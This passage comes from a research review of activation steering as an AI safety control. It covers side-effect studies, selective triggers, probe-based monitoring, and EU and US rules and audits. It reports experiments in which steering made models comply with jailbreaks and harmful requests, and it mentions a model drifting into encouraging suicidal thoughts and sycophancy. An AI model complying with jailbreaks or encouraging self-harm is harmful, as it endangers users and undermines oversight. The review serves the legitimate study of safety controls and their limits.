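COAST has no trigger. It steers harmless and harmful requests alike, but tries to make each change in the way that disturbs other tasks least. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, start from the fact that activations vary much more in some directions than in others. They record this variation in a matrix Σ (sigma), which is closely related to the covariance of the activations. Each entry is the average product of two of the activation's numbers over a sample of ordinary text. If h is the original activation and x the steered one, the estimated damage is

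J = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

Changes along heavily used directions therefore count for more. The developer sets how closely x must point along the steering direction, and x must have the same length as h. Many activations meet both conditions, and COAST searches them for the one with the smallest J.

Suppose an activation h consists of three numbers, (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the steering direction is the third. The developer wants the third number to be 0.6. Slerp, which rotates h straight towards the steering direction, gives (0.48, 0.64, 0.6). If Σ assigns weights of 9, 1 and 1 to the three numbers, J is about 0.52. COAST changes the first number less and the second more, giving roughly (0.57, 0.56, 0.6) and a J of about 0.42. The intended change to the third number accounts for 0.36 of each total, so COAST cuts the avoidable damage by more than half.

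The quality of the weights depends on the sample of text used to compute them. A direction that matters for calculating drug doses but rarely comes up in the sample would get a low weight, and COAST would do little to avoid disturbing it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using text from the relevant field where there is one.

They tested COAST on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using six benchmarks of 100 questions each. At equal steering success, it was up to 20% more accurate than simply adding a vector. Its advantage over Slerp was tiny. Averaged over all steering strengths, the two methods differed by at most 0.33 points in accuracy on any model, sometimes in Slerp's favour, and by at most about 2 points in steering success. Slerp also preserves the activation's length but doesn't use Σ, so most of the gain over adding a vector probably comes from preserving length rather than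 from using Σ.

The researchers were steering towards jailbreaks, so "success" meant that the model complied with harmful requests. The experiment shows how much capability a model keeps under strong steering, but it doesn't show that COAST makes a model safer.

J could also serve as a warning of capability loss that takes little compute. On Qwen2.5 14B, its correlation with accuracy was below −0.9 on all six benchmarks. But the data points were the same two methods at different strengths, so almost any quantity that grows with strength would correlate with accuracy. To replace benchmark tests, J would have to predict which of two equally strong vectors lowers accuracy more.

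### Running costs

Computing overhead is a weak objection to any of these methods. Herbster and colleagues timed Llama 3.3 70B at 60.9 milliseconds per token without steering and between 60.6 and 61.3 with their three methods. They attribute the differences to measurement noise. They timed one request at a time, so the figures may not hold for a server that handles many at once. The DSAS gate needs 2d + 2 arithmetic operations per token at each steered layer, where d is the length of the activation. When d is 4,096, that is 8,194 operations, a negligible part of a layer's work. COAST runs a short search for every activation and is the slowest, generating 0.9% to 4.0% fewer tokens per second than the unsteered model.

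Steering takes more work before deployment than during it. The best layers for StTP and StMP were 29% to 40% of the way through Llama but about halfway through Qwen, so Herbster and colleagues conclude that each new model needs its own layer search.

### Thresholds set in English

A threshold marks what is normal for the text used to calibrate it. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, tested whether the capping threshold for Qwen 3 32B also fits normal behaviour in other languages. They translated a subset of the roles and questions into 30 languages and recorded the model's default activations in each, at the layers Lu and colleagues had capped.

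The model's average default activation lay above the English cap in English but below it in all 30 other languages, so capping would change its ordinary replies in those languages. The gap was generally largest for languages with the least text on the web. Selective steering is supposed to leave harmless requests alone, and on this evidence an English cap would not do so for someone writing in Swahili or Burmese. Yoo and colleagues did not test capping in these languages, so the resulting loss in performance is unknown. It could be small if the model tolerates the change well, but an English benchmark can't measure it.

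The Assistant Axis transfers across languages better than the threshold τ does. The researchers built a separate axis for each language and measured its cosine similarity to the English one, where 1 would mean the same direction. The similarity ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, compared with 0.97 between two separate runs in English. Yet when they steered uniformly against a persona-based jailbreak in nine languages, the English axis worked about as well as each language's own. Strong steering in that test cut clearly harmful answers from 51% to 23%. A developer might therefore keep the English direction and recalibrate only τ.

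Recalibration would need measurements in each language, because the amount of text available in a language does not reliably indicate how similar its axis is to the English one. Chinese is among the best-represented languages on the web, but its axis had a similarity of only 0.62 with the English axis. The study used machine translation without human checks, which may have exaggerated some differences, although the default activations showed a similar trend in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

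### When the trigger misses

Uniform steering acts on every request, including harmful ones that nobody anticipated, but selective steering gives no protection when harmful behaviour leaves the projection on the safe side of the threshold.

The Assistant Axis measures character, which is only loosely connected to harm. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen 3 32B and the other models a role in one message and made a harmful request in the next. The models' projection onto the axis after the first message correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful answers. For example, angels and demons lie at similar distances from the assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. Still, models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers in this test. The main safety test also used only jailbreaks that change the model's character, so it provides little evidence about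 attacks that get a harmful answer from a model that still behaves as a polite assistant.

The honesty trigger has a similar limitation, since it is designed to respond to dishonesty, not to advice that is harmful but sincere. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, which made it misaligned on unrelated subjects too. Steering with the honesty vector from the original model raised the fine-tuned model's MASK score above the original level, but the rate of misaligned answers fell only from 40.7% to 24.2% with StTP and 20.8% with StMP.

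A developer can reduce misses by moving the threshold so that the trigger acts more often, but this also causes more false alarms. Lu and colleagues tried this with caps at the 50th and 75th percentiles, and both gave a worse balance between safety and capability than the 25th.

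## Tests for damage that general benchmarks do not show

MMLU and GSM8K contain no harmful requests and no misleading documents, so a model can keep its scores on both while becoming less safe or less useful. Several studies published in 2026 looked for this kind of damage and found it at settings where benchmark scores or fluency had barely changed.

### Three kinds of specificity

Safety training often makes a model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. A developer might use steering to reduce these refusals. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested what else this steering changes. They also tested steering that makes a model follow a document in its prompt even when the document contradicts what the model learned in training. They call steering specific if it changes only the intended behaviour,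 and they distinguish three kinds of specificity.

| Kind of specificity | What should stay the same | Example: fewer needless refusals | Example: following documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Fluency and unrelated abilities | The model still solves maths problems | The model still solves maths problems |
| Control | A closely related behaviour | It still refuses to explain how to make a bomb | It still answers from memory when it has no document |
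| Robust | The related behaviour under hostile or unusual conditions | It still refuses when the request comes with a jailbreak | It ignores a document that doesn't answer the question |

Most earlier research checked only general specificity. Of the twelve earlier papers that Goyal and Daumé reviewed, eight measured fluency or benchmark performance, two examined a related behaviour, and none tested that behaviour under attack. SteerScope, which came later, includes compliance with harmful requests, but only as part of its average.

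### Which kinds survived steering

Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They chose each steering strength to make the model answer as many harmless requests as possible while still refusing harmful ones. For the robustness test, they combined 100 harmful requests with 25 known jailbreaks, and a separate safety model judged the answers. The table gives the score before steering and the range of scores across the five methods after steering.

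| Model | MMLU accuracy | Safe answers to plain harmful requests | Safe answers to the same kind of request with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55%, then 47–58% | 97%, then 87–98% | 55%, then 25–36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62%, then 33–61% | 88%, then 85–93% | 60%, then 42–55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49%, then 41–51% | 95%, then 87–96% | 92%, then 77–84% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 29%, then 28–29% | 92%, then 96% | 60%, then 44–50% |

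Steering largely preserved refusal of plain harmful requests, but it made every model more vulnerable to jailbreaks. The clearest case is partial orthogonalisation, a method designed to protect justified refusals. On Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the MMLU score by 1 point, raised GSM8K by 2 and lowered safety on plain harmful requests by 3. With jailbreaks, safe answers fell from 55% to 30%. A developer who ran only the first three tests would probably have approved it.

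The evidence for general specificity is weaker than the researchers' summary suggests. They found only one statistically significant loss on MMLU, a 29-point drop with one method on Qwen. But each test had only 500 questions, and two methods lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 7 and 8 points. Neither drop was statistically significant, though both would exceed even a 5-point limit.

Goyal and Daumé suggest a reason for the jailbreak result. Jailbreaks disguise harmful requests, and the disguised requests lay close to harmless ones in the model's activations. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore makes it more willing to answer the disguised ones too. Adding examples of justified refusals to the data used to build the vector made little difference. For a difference-of-averages vector on Llama 3.1 8B, the fall was 28 points with or without them. Goyal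 and Daumé say a developer could also tune the vector against known jailbreaks, but they warn that this may not protect against new ones.

The experiment compared steered models only with unsteered ones. A prompt or fine-tuning that reduced refusals by the same amount might also have made the models easier to jailbreak, so some of that effect may come from making a model less cautious by any method. However, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found across model families and sizes that steering for a harmless purpose, with vectors that don't target refusal, can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests.

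The document experiment showed the same pattern without an attacker. One question asked who won the 1994 American college basketball championship, and the distracting document named the 1996 winner. Without a document, steering changed accuracy on such questions by at most 7 points. With a distracting document, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 46% to between 21% and 25%, and Qwen's fell from 25% to between 1% and 8%. The models had apparently learned to rely on whatever document they received. This would matter to a company whose model answers from search results, because searches often return passages that are on the right subject but don't contain the answer.

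### How one safety behaviour affects another

Goyal and Daumé checked one related behaviour for each use of steering. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) checked many more in *SteeringSafety*, using 18 datasets in nine areas such as refusal, bias, hallucination, social behaviour and moral judgement. They used five methods to steer three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, either to reduce two kinds of hallucination, reduce two kinds of bias, or suppress refusal. They then measured all nine areas, including those they had not targeted.

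They call unintended changes in the other areas entanglement and measure it as

E = √[(d₁² + … + dₙ²)/n]

where each d is the change on one of the n datasets outside the target area. If three datasets change by 0, +3 and −4 points, E is √(25/3), or about 2.9 points. Squaring removes the sign, so an improvement raises E as much as an equal loss. A high value shows that steering changed the model in ways nobody intended, but not that it made the model worse.

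Reasoning changed least, with entanglement below 2% in every case. This is compatible with the 10-point average fall that Raj measured on GSM8K, because the main reasoning tests here were multiple-choice. Moral and political judgements changed much more, and so did social behaviours such as flattering users or prolonging conversations. Entanglement in these areas exceeded 10% on Llama 3.1 8B and reached about 5% on the other two models. Reasoning benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to the areas that steering affects most.

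The worst single result was a 76% deterioration in a social behaviour. Some of the large effects, such as a drop of up to 26% in scores on everyday moral questions, came from suppressing refusal, which no developer would do as a safety control. But reducing hallucination is a plausible safety goal, and it had serious side effects too. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B to stop contradicting the documents it received, the model became much more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests, even with selective steering.

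Steering against hallucination also moved Gemma 2 2B's political answers to the left and Llama 3.1 8B's to the right. The largest shifts were 28% left and 25% right, although the conference page for *SteeringSafety* gives 19% and 21%. Shifts of either size would matter to a developer who had promised political neutrality. Anyone who predicted one model's shift from the other's would have got the direction wrong.

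Some precautions reduced entanglement. In the standard setup, Siu and colleagues rejected any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. When they dropped this check, steering against hallucination or refusal worked better, but entanglement often more than doubled. Selective steering reversed much of that increase, though it worked poorly for bias. The bias questions were too similar to the ordinary instructions used for calibration, so the trigger fired when it should not have.

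### A matrix of 67 behaviours

Even 18 datasets cover only the side effects that someone thought to test for. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured a wider range, with 67 behaviours on Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. These range from empathy and humour to checking code for security problems and detecting harmful intent.

The researchers built a steering vector for each behaviour from about 50 contrasting pairs of prompts. They kept the vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they targeted, which left between 47 and 52 per model. They applied each vector at five strengths to 96 prompts and generated four answers at each strength. A larger model then scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

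The results form a cross-effect matrix, in which each row is a steered behaviour and each column a measured one. For each entry, the researchers fit a straight line to the scores across steering strengths and record the line's total change over that range. If steering for initiative raises the average empathy score steadily from 2.0 at the most negative strength to 2.4 at the most positive, the entry in the initiative row and empathy column is +0.4.

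Between 33% and 50% of the entries showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical side effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the strongest tenth on the two larger models changed it by more than 0.75. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007, so general disturbance does not explain the results. The researchers also limited steering to strengths at which perplexity rose by no more than 20% and the text did not become repetitive, so a reader would probably have seen nothing wrong with most of these answers.

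About 64% of the variation in the matrix followed one pattern, in which steering tended to make answers either more elaborate, with more examples and suggestions, or more terse. A developer who steers for some other quality is therefore likely to make the model more or less forthcoming as well. Answer length alone explained at most 19% of the variation. But about half of the individual side effects remained mostly intact after the researchers removed this pattern, and on the two Gemma models the pattern explained less than half of the effect on the main safety behaviours.

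### Predicting side effects in advance

Nguyen and colleagues designed COAST and present it as a foundation for steering with "predictable side effects". A common shortcut is to compare two steering vectors by cosine similarity, assuming that vectors with similar directions have similar effects.

Ong and colleagues found that the similarity between steering vectors predicts side effects poorly. On behaviours held out from the fit, the best version of the similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and plain cosine similarity explained at most 19%. Part of the problem is that the similarity between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it cannot correctly predict both side effects when they have opposite signs. On Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering for thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering for disclosure of uncertainty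 made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

In this study, vectors more similar to the model's refusal direction did not increase refusal more, so a developer who checks only this similarity cannot take a low value as evidence that a new vector is safe. The researchers measured refusal on borderline requests and did not test jailbreaks, where similarity might be more informative.

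They propose a forecast that needs no steered text. It predicts the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j as

M̂ᵢⱼ = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

Here vᵢ is the steering vector. The matrix W estimates how a change at the steered layer will appear four or five layers later, and rⱼ is a probe, a simple classifier that detects behaviour j from the activations at that later layer. If Wvᵢ is (1, −2) and rⱼ is (0.5, 1), the forecast is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so steering with vᵢ should suppress behaviour j. The researchers fit W and the probes on at most 2,039 unsteered answers per model, while measuring the full matrix of steering effects took about 128,000 steered answers.

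The results support a more modest claim than the researchers' statement that side effects are largely predictable. For steered behaviours the forecast had not seen, the rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects averaged 0.35 to 0.39. Cosine similarity reached 0.14 to 0.28, and measurement noise would limit a perfect forecast to 0.83 to 0.91. Among the tenth of cases with the strongest predicted effects, the forecast gave the correct direction 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Cosine similarity was correct in 66% to 75% of the cases it flagged, and the forecast's advantage over it could be chance.

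The forecast's main weakness for safety work is that the cases it flagged included only about a fifth of the largest real side effects, although it predicted the direction correctly for at least 90% of those it caught. A developer could use the forecast to decide which behaviours to test first, but could not treat behaviours it did not flag as safe.

The matrix depends on an AI judge. A second judge from another company's model family agreed closely with the first, with a rank correlation of 0.93 on the answers both scored. Agreement with people was less certain. One of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and the ratings met the study's standard for agreement with the judge on only four, including detecting harmful intent.

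### A clinical test of error correction

The studies discussed so far measured steering's unintended effects. Steering can also have too little of the intended effect, even when the model's activations contain the necessary information. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical triage, which means deciding which patients need urgent attention.

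The researchers used 400 short cases, half written by a physician and half taken from real patient messages with identifying details removed. Three physicians judged 144 of the cases to be hazardous and 256 to be benign. Qwen2.5 7B detected 65 of the hazards (45%), and Steerling-8B, a model with a built-in layer of labelled concepts, detected 51 (35%). The researchers then tried four ways of correcting the misses by changing activations. For each method, they counted the missed hazards it corrected and the correct detections it turned into misses.

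| Method | Model | Strongest reported setting | Misses corrected | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing hazard-related concepts | Steerling-8B | Concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Clamping sparse-autoencoder features | Qwen2.5 7B | Twice the usual activation | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Adding a correction vector at layer 22 | Qwen2.5 7B | α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
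| Adding a correction vector at layer 23 | Qwen2.5 7B | α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling figures cover only the physician-written cases. Changing random concepts in that model had about the same effect as changing hazard-related ones, so the 17 corrections are not evidence of targeted control. The sparse autoencoder may have failed because the researchers trained it on only these 400 cases. It used an average of 1,455 features per token, several times as many as Templeton and colleagues' much larger dictionaries did.

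The vector at layer 23 did best, raising the number of detected hazards from 65 (45%) to 80 (56%), but it left 60 of the original 79 misses uncorrected. At α = 1, it corrected five misses and broke five correct detections. Counting the two separately matters because overall sensitivity (the share of hazards detected) would have stayed at 45% while ten patients received different advice. The researchers also calculated the vector from the same hazard cases they tested it on, so it might do worse on new patients. Their comparison of methods leaves out benign cases, where steering might have caused false alarms.

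Yet the model's activations appeared to contain information about whether a case was hazardous. A probe trained to separate hazardous from benign cases reached an AUROC of 98.2%, so it would rank a random hazardous case above a random benign one 98.2% of the time. Basu and colleagues subtract the model's 45% sensitivity from this figure and report a 53-point gap between the information in the activations and the model's output.

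That subtraction isn't valid, because AUROC measures how well a model ranks cases, while sensitivity depends on the threshold for raising an alarm. The 45% figure is also probably too low. The program that read the answers looked for certain phrases and often missed advice such as contacting the patient's doctor. With an improved version, the model's measured sensitivity rose to 73%, which suggests that about half of the 79 misses were acceptable answers. The researchers reply that the error affects steered and unsteered answers equally. That partly protects the comparison, but it is still unclear how many of the 19 corrections helped a patient.

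The probe's score may also be too high. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign cases came from real messages. A classifier that only distinguished the physician's writing style from that of real messages would therefore reach an AUROC of about 83%. The probe scored much higher, but some of its success could still come from style.

Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person, instead of trying to make the model correct itself. Suppose 60 of 1,000 messages are hazardous, the same share as in the real messages, and a probe catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the benign ones. Staff would then review 101 messages, 54 of them hazardous. The 90% and 5% rates are invented, and the study's 12 real hazards are too few to establish actual ones. A monitor doesn't change the model's answers,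 so it causes no capability loss, but it requires staff time and will miss some hazards. Where a person can review cases before anyone acts on them, it is a serious alternative to requiring steering.

### How far the results apply to larger models

The largest model in these four studies has 12 billion parameters, and developers' best models are much larger. The limited evidence on size gives no reason to expect the side effects to disappear in larger models. Siu and colleagues found similar patterns in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and social behaviours were always the most sensitive to refusal steering. In Ong and colleagues' matrix, 49% of entries for Gemma 3 12B showed significant side effects, compared with 33% for Gemma 3 4B, although the researchers set the steering strengths separately for each model.

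Strong safety training may not prevent the problem either. Llama 3.2 3B gave safe answers to 92% of jailbreak attempts before steering, far more than the other models Goyal and Daumé tested, and steering still lowered that share by 8 to 15 percentage points. However, a commercial service may have filters outside the model that would block some of the harmful answers, so a fall in the model's own resistance doesn't translate directly into harm to users.

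The size and direction of side effects carry over much less well, since even models of similar size shifted in opposite political directions. These studies are good evidence about which behaviours to test in a large model, but they don't reliably predict the results, so the developer would have to run the tests on its own model. Ong and colleagues' full matrix took roughly 200 hours of computing per model on a single graphics processor. Any company that trains large models could afford this, even if the cost rises steeply with model size.

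## What regulations, audit schemes and developers' practice say about steering

Lawmakers have so far written duties about results, such as reducing risk or reaching an appropriate level of accuracy. None of the laws and codes in the table mentions activation steering. Such a duty could still require steering in practice if a developer had no other way to meet it. It is hard to show that no other way exists, because a prompt, fine-tuning or a separate monitor can often do a similar job with a smaller loss of capability.

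| Instrument | Who has to comply | Main duty on mitigation | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems | Reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
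| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Since August 2025 |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Providers that choose to sign it | Appropriate safety mitigations | Published July 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish safety plans and report incidents | From January 2027 |

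### "As far as technically feasible"

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, places heavy duties on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or triages emergency patients. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of these duties from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as these two, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The wording of Articles 9 and 15 did not change.

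Article 9, on risk management, comes closest to requiring steering. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, a provider must eliminate or reduce the risks it has identified "in as far as technically feasible" through adequate design and development. Steering is feasible, since vectors are quick to build and take little compute to run, and Herbster and colleagues' selective methods made a model noticeably more honest. A regulator could argue that a provider who knows its system misleads people but doesn't use such a method has not reduced the risk as far as is feasible.

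The provider would have two good replies. First, Article 9 concerns the risk and not the technique, so a provider who gets the same reduction from fine-tuning has met the duty. Second, measures must be appropriate and targeted as well as feasible, and must strike a balance between the Act's requirements, which include accuracy. An earlier draft would have required providers to reduce risks as far as possible, but under the final wording a provider can cite capability loss as a reason for not steering.

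It is less clear whether a provider must keep reducing a risk that is already acceptable. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, which suggests a stopping point, but its wording on feasibility contains no such limit. A provider whose model has a tolerable level of sycophancy would comply without using an available steering vector if the duty ends at acceptable risk, but might not if the duty covers every feasible reduction. No court has had reason to decide this, since the duty does not apply yet.

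Basu and colleagues' triage experiment shows how Article 9 might apply to a real product. Their best vector corrected more missed hazards than it created, which looks like a feasible reduction in risk. But a monitor that refers doubtful messages to staff might catch more hazards without changing the model. Article 9 requires testing to identify the most appropriate measures, so a provider who had compared the two and chosen the monitor would have a strong case, unlike one who had tested neither. For now, this duty to compare candidate measures is probably the most that Article 9 implies about steering.

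Providers who steer must also test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand. Raj's procedure fits this wording well because it sets a capability-loss budget in advance. The Act does not specify how large that budget should be, for example 1 point or 5.

### Accuracy and robustness

A high-risk system that uses steering must also meet Article 15, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the instructions for use must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it. The provider should declare the accuracy of the steered model, because that is what the customer receives. If accuracy is 82% without steering and 79% with it, the declared figure should be 79%.

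A single average score will often not be enough. Article 13, reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, requires the instructions to include known circumstances that may affect accuracy and, when appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. A provider would probably fall short of Article 13 if it knew that steering reduced its product's performance more on maths problems or in languages other than English, as Raj and Yang and colleagues found for their models, but declared only an English multiple-choice score.

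Article 15 also covers robustness and cybersecurity, requiring a system to be as resilient as possible to errors and to resist outsiders' attempts to change its outputs. Steering can help a system resist such attempts, since Wu and colleagues found a vector harder to override than a system prompt when the user told the model to ignore its instructions. But Goyal and Daumé's steered models, which refused fewer harmless requests, were also easier to jailbreak, so a provider could reduce one risk under Article 9 and create a problem under Article 15.

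Article 15 does not specify what level of accuracy or resilience is appropriate, and leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in the robustness provisions for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

### Two side effects of the 2026 amendments

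Under the Digital Omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market when the new duties begin is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Adding a steering vector to an older system might therefore bring the whole system under the Act, but it is unclear whether a vector counts as a significant change. A vector alters neither the weights nor the prompt, but Sprejer and colleagues' default settings cut accuracy by 12 to 18 points, which supports treating the change as significant. The rule gives cautious providers a reason not to steer an old system, even where steering would make it safer.

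The other amendment concerns companies that build high-risk products on someone else's model, which they normally can't steer themselves. The amended Article 25 requires a written agreement between such a company and its supplier that specifies the technical access and other help the company needs to comply, "based on the generally acknowledged state of the art". If steering became part of that state of the art, a maker of hospital software could argue that its supplier has to provide a way to steer. The amendments also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

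### General-purpose models

Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, whatever product they end up in. The version on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page requires providers to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". It names no technique for mitigating them. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives risk-management policies as its example of how to do so. Article 55 applies the words "state of the art" to the protocols and tools for evaluation, not to the mitigations. A provider could thus be at fault more easily for using outdated tests of a model's dangers than for choosing an older way of reducing them.

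Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to use safety mitigations that are appropriate and sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. The examples include:

- filtering training data
- monitoring and filtering what goes into and comes out of the model
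- changing the model's behaviour in the interests of safety, for instance by fine-tuning it to refuse certain requests
- releasing access in stages
- emerging mitigations, such as methods for making a model's written reasoning more transparent

Steering changes the model's behaviour, so a signatory could use it and cite this list, though no single entry is compulsory. The robustness requirement is also a difficulty for steering, given Goyal and Daumé's jailbreak results.

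Signatories to the Code commit to a state-of-the-art framework for managing systemic risk and to model evaluations that are at least state of the art, but their mitigations need only be appropriate. Under the chapter's preamble, a new method counts as an advance in the state of the art if it achieves equal or better safety more efficiently. This favours whichever control gives the same protection with less loss of performance. The evidence on large models suggests that this would often be a good prompt, though selective steering could qualify where users try to get the model to ignore its instructions.

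Signing the Code gives limited protection. According to the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, codes of practice do not create a presumption of conformity, so a signatory is not automatically taken to have complied. Providers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. Those who don't sign have to show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. A developer could in theory offer steering as such a means, but would need evidence of its benefit and its side effects.

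### What the AI Office can order

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gained much stronger powers in August 2026. The compliance vendor RiskTemplate (2026) puts the maximum fine for providers of these models at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Article 93 of the Act also lets the Commission request mitigation measures when its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk.

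The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office added powers over a finished AI system, such as a developer's own chatbot, if the same company or group developed both the system and its underlying model. The AI Office can demand access and explanations, inspect premises and order the company to take any measures needed to comply. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. It can't yet use these powers to enforce Articles 9 and 15, which will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

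These powers are more likely than any general rule to make steering compulsory. Before finding a breach, the AI Office has to explain to the company what measures it is considering. The company may offer commitments, and the AI Office can make them binding. Suppose an investigation found that a chatbot encouraged distressed users to harm themselves, and the developer offered to apply activation capping. If the AI Office made that commitment binding, the developer would have to keep the cap in place or face a fine, while its competitors could still use other measures.

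A binding commitment would have to specify the layer, direction and threshold, or else the result they have to achieve. A developer that promised only to "use capping" could set the cap so low that it almost never acted. The AI Office can also reopen a case if the company supplied incomplete or misleading information, and a developer that reported the safety gain but left out a 10-point loss on maths would risk this.

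The closest thing to an official EU list of technical controls is in the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, and it doesn't include steering. The preamble suggests safeguards such as refusal training, safe prompt design, content filters and abuse detection in connection with a ban in the amended AI Act. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A system not intended for this purpose can still fall under the ban if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The list isn't exhaustive, and the ban mainly concerns images, video and audio.

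Still, its test for safeguards could influence how regulators judge other controls. Safeguards count as adequate if they match state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The assessment also considers foreseeable workarounds that need no significant technical modification. A steering vector shipped as a separate file with an open-weight model would do badly on this test, because a user could choose not to load it. Saving the same change in the weights would make it somewhat harder to remove.

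### California and New York

The two main American laws on frontier models rely on disclosure. California's SB 53 (2025) covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it mitigates catastrophic risks. The developer chooses the mitigations. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach.

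SB 53 can still require a developer to use steering if its published framework commits to it, for example by including activation capping, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A developer that never mentions steering has no such duty, so developers have a reason to describe their controls in general terms, which leaves outsiders with less to check.

Many plausible uses of steering also fall outside these laws. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The harm from ordinary sycophancy falls far below these thresholds. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) compared the two state laws with the EU Code across four kinds of risk.

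| Kind of risk | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Partly covered | Fully covered |
| Unintended system behaviour | Partly covered | Fully covered |
| Information security | Fully covered | Fully covered |
| Emergent social phenomena | Not covered | Partly covered |

The last row includes emotional dependence on AI and facilitating self-harm. Lu and colleagues' example of a model that drifted into encouraging suicidal thoughts belongs in that row. So one of the better arguments for activation capping concerns a harm that the state laws do not cover and the EU Code covers only in part.

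Federal law could displace both Acts. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so pre-emption depends on Congress or the courts. If SB 53 were pre-empted, a developer's published framework would remain a voluntary promise, but California could no longer penalise the developer for breaking it.

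### What an auditor can hold a developer to

In frontier AI auditing, as Brundage and colleagues define it, outsiders with access to non-public information rigorously check developers' safety and security claims. Under their proposal, auditors also compare a developer's practice with its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. None of these currently requires steering, so an auditor would have little basis for faulting a developer merely for omitting it.

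They describe standards for third-party assessment as at an early stage, though changing quickly. As of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access ordinary users have, and assessments concentrated on what models can do or tend to do. Outside assessments of mitigations were comparatively rare. This matters for steering because a test of the finished model shows how it behaves but not how much of that behaviour comes from the steering vector. To measure the vector's effect, an auditor would have to run the model with and without it.

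*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest covers one system over a few weeks or months, mainly through the developer's ordinary interface. The highest would be continuous and able to detect deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues regard METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk as one of the first audits at the lowest level, and consider the top two levels not yet technically feasible. An auditor at the lowest level could check a claim that a steered model loses no more than 3 points on agreed benchmarks, but ruling out a different steering strength on the public service would require a more extensive audit.

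Brundage and colleagues call that second problem configuration drift. A favourable audit can become misleading when the developer changes a filter threshold or a system prompt, even if the model's weights stay the same. Steering strength is especially easy to change, and small changes matter because performance losses grow faster than strength. An audit finding about steering should therefore lapse when the operating point changes or the developer updates the model. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state such conditions explicitly.

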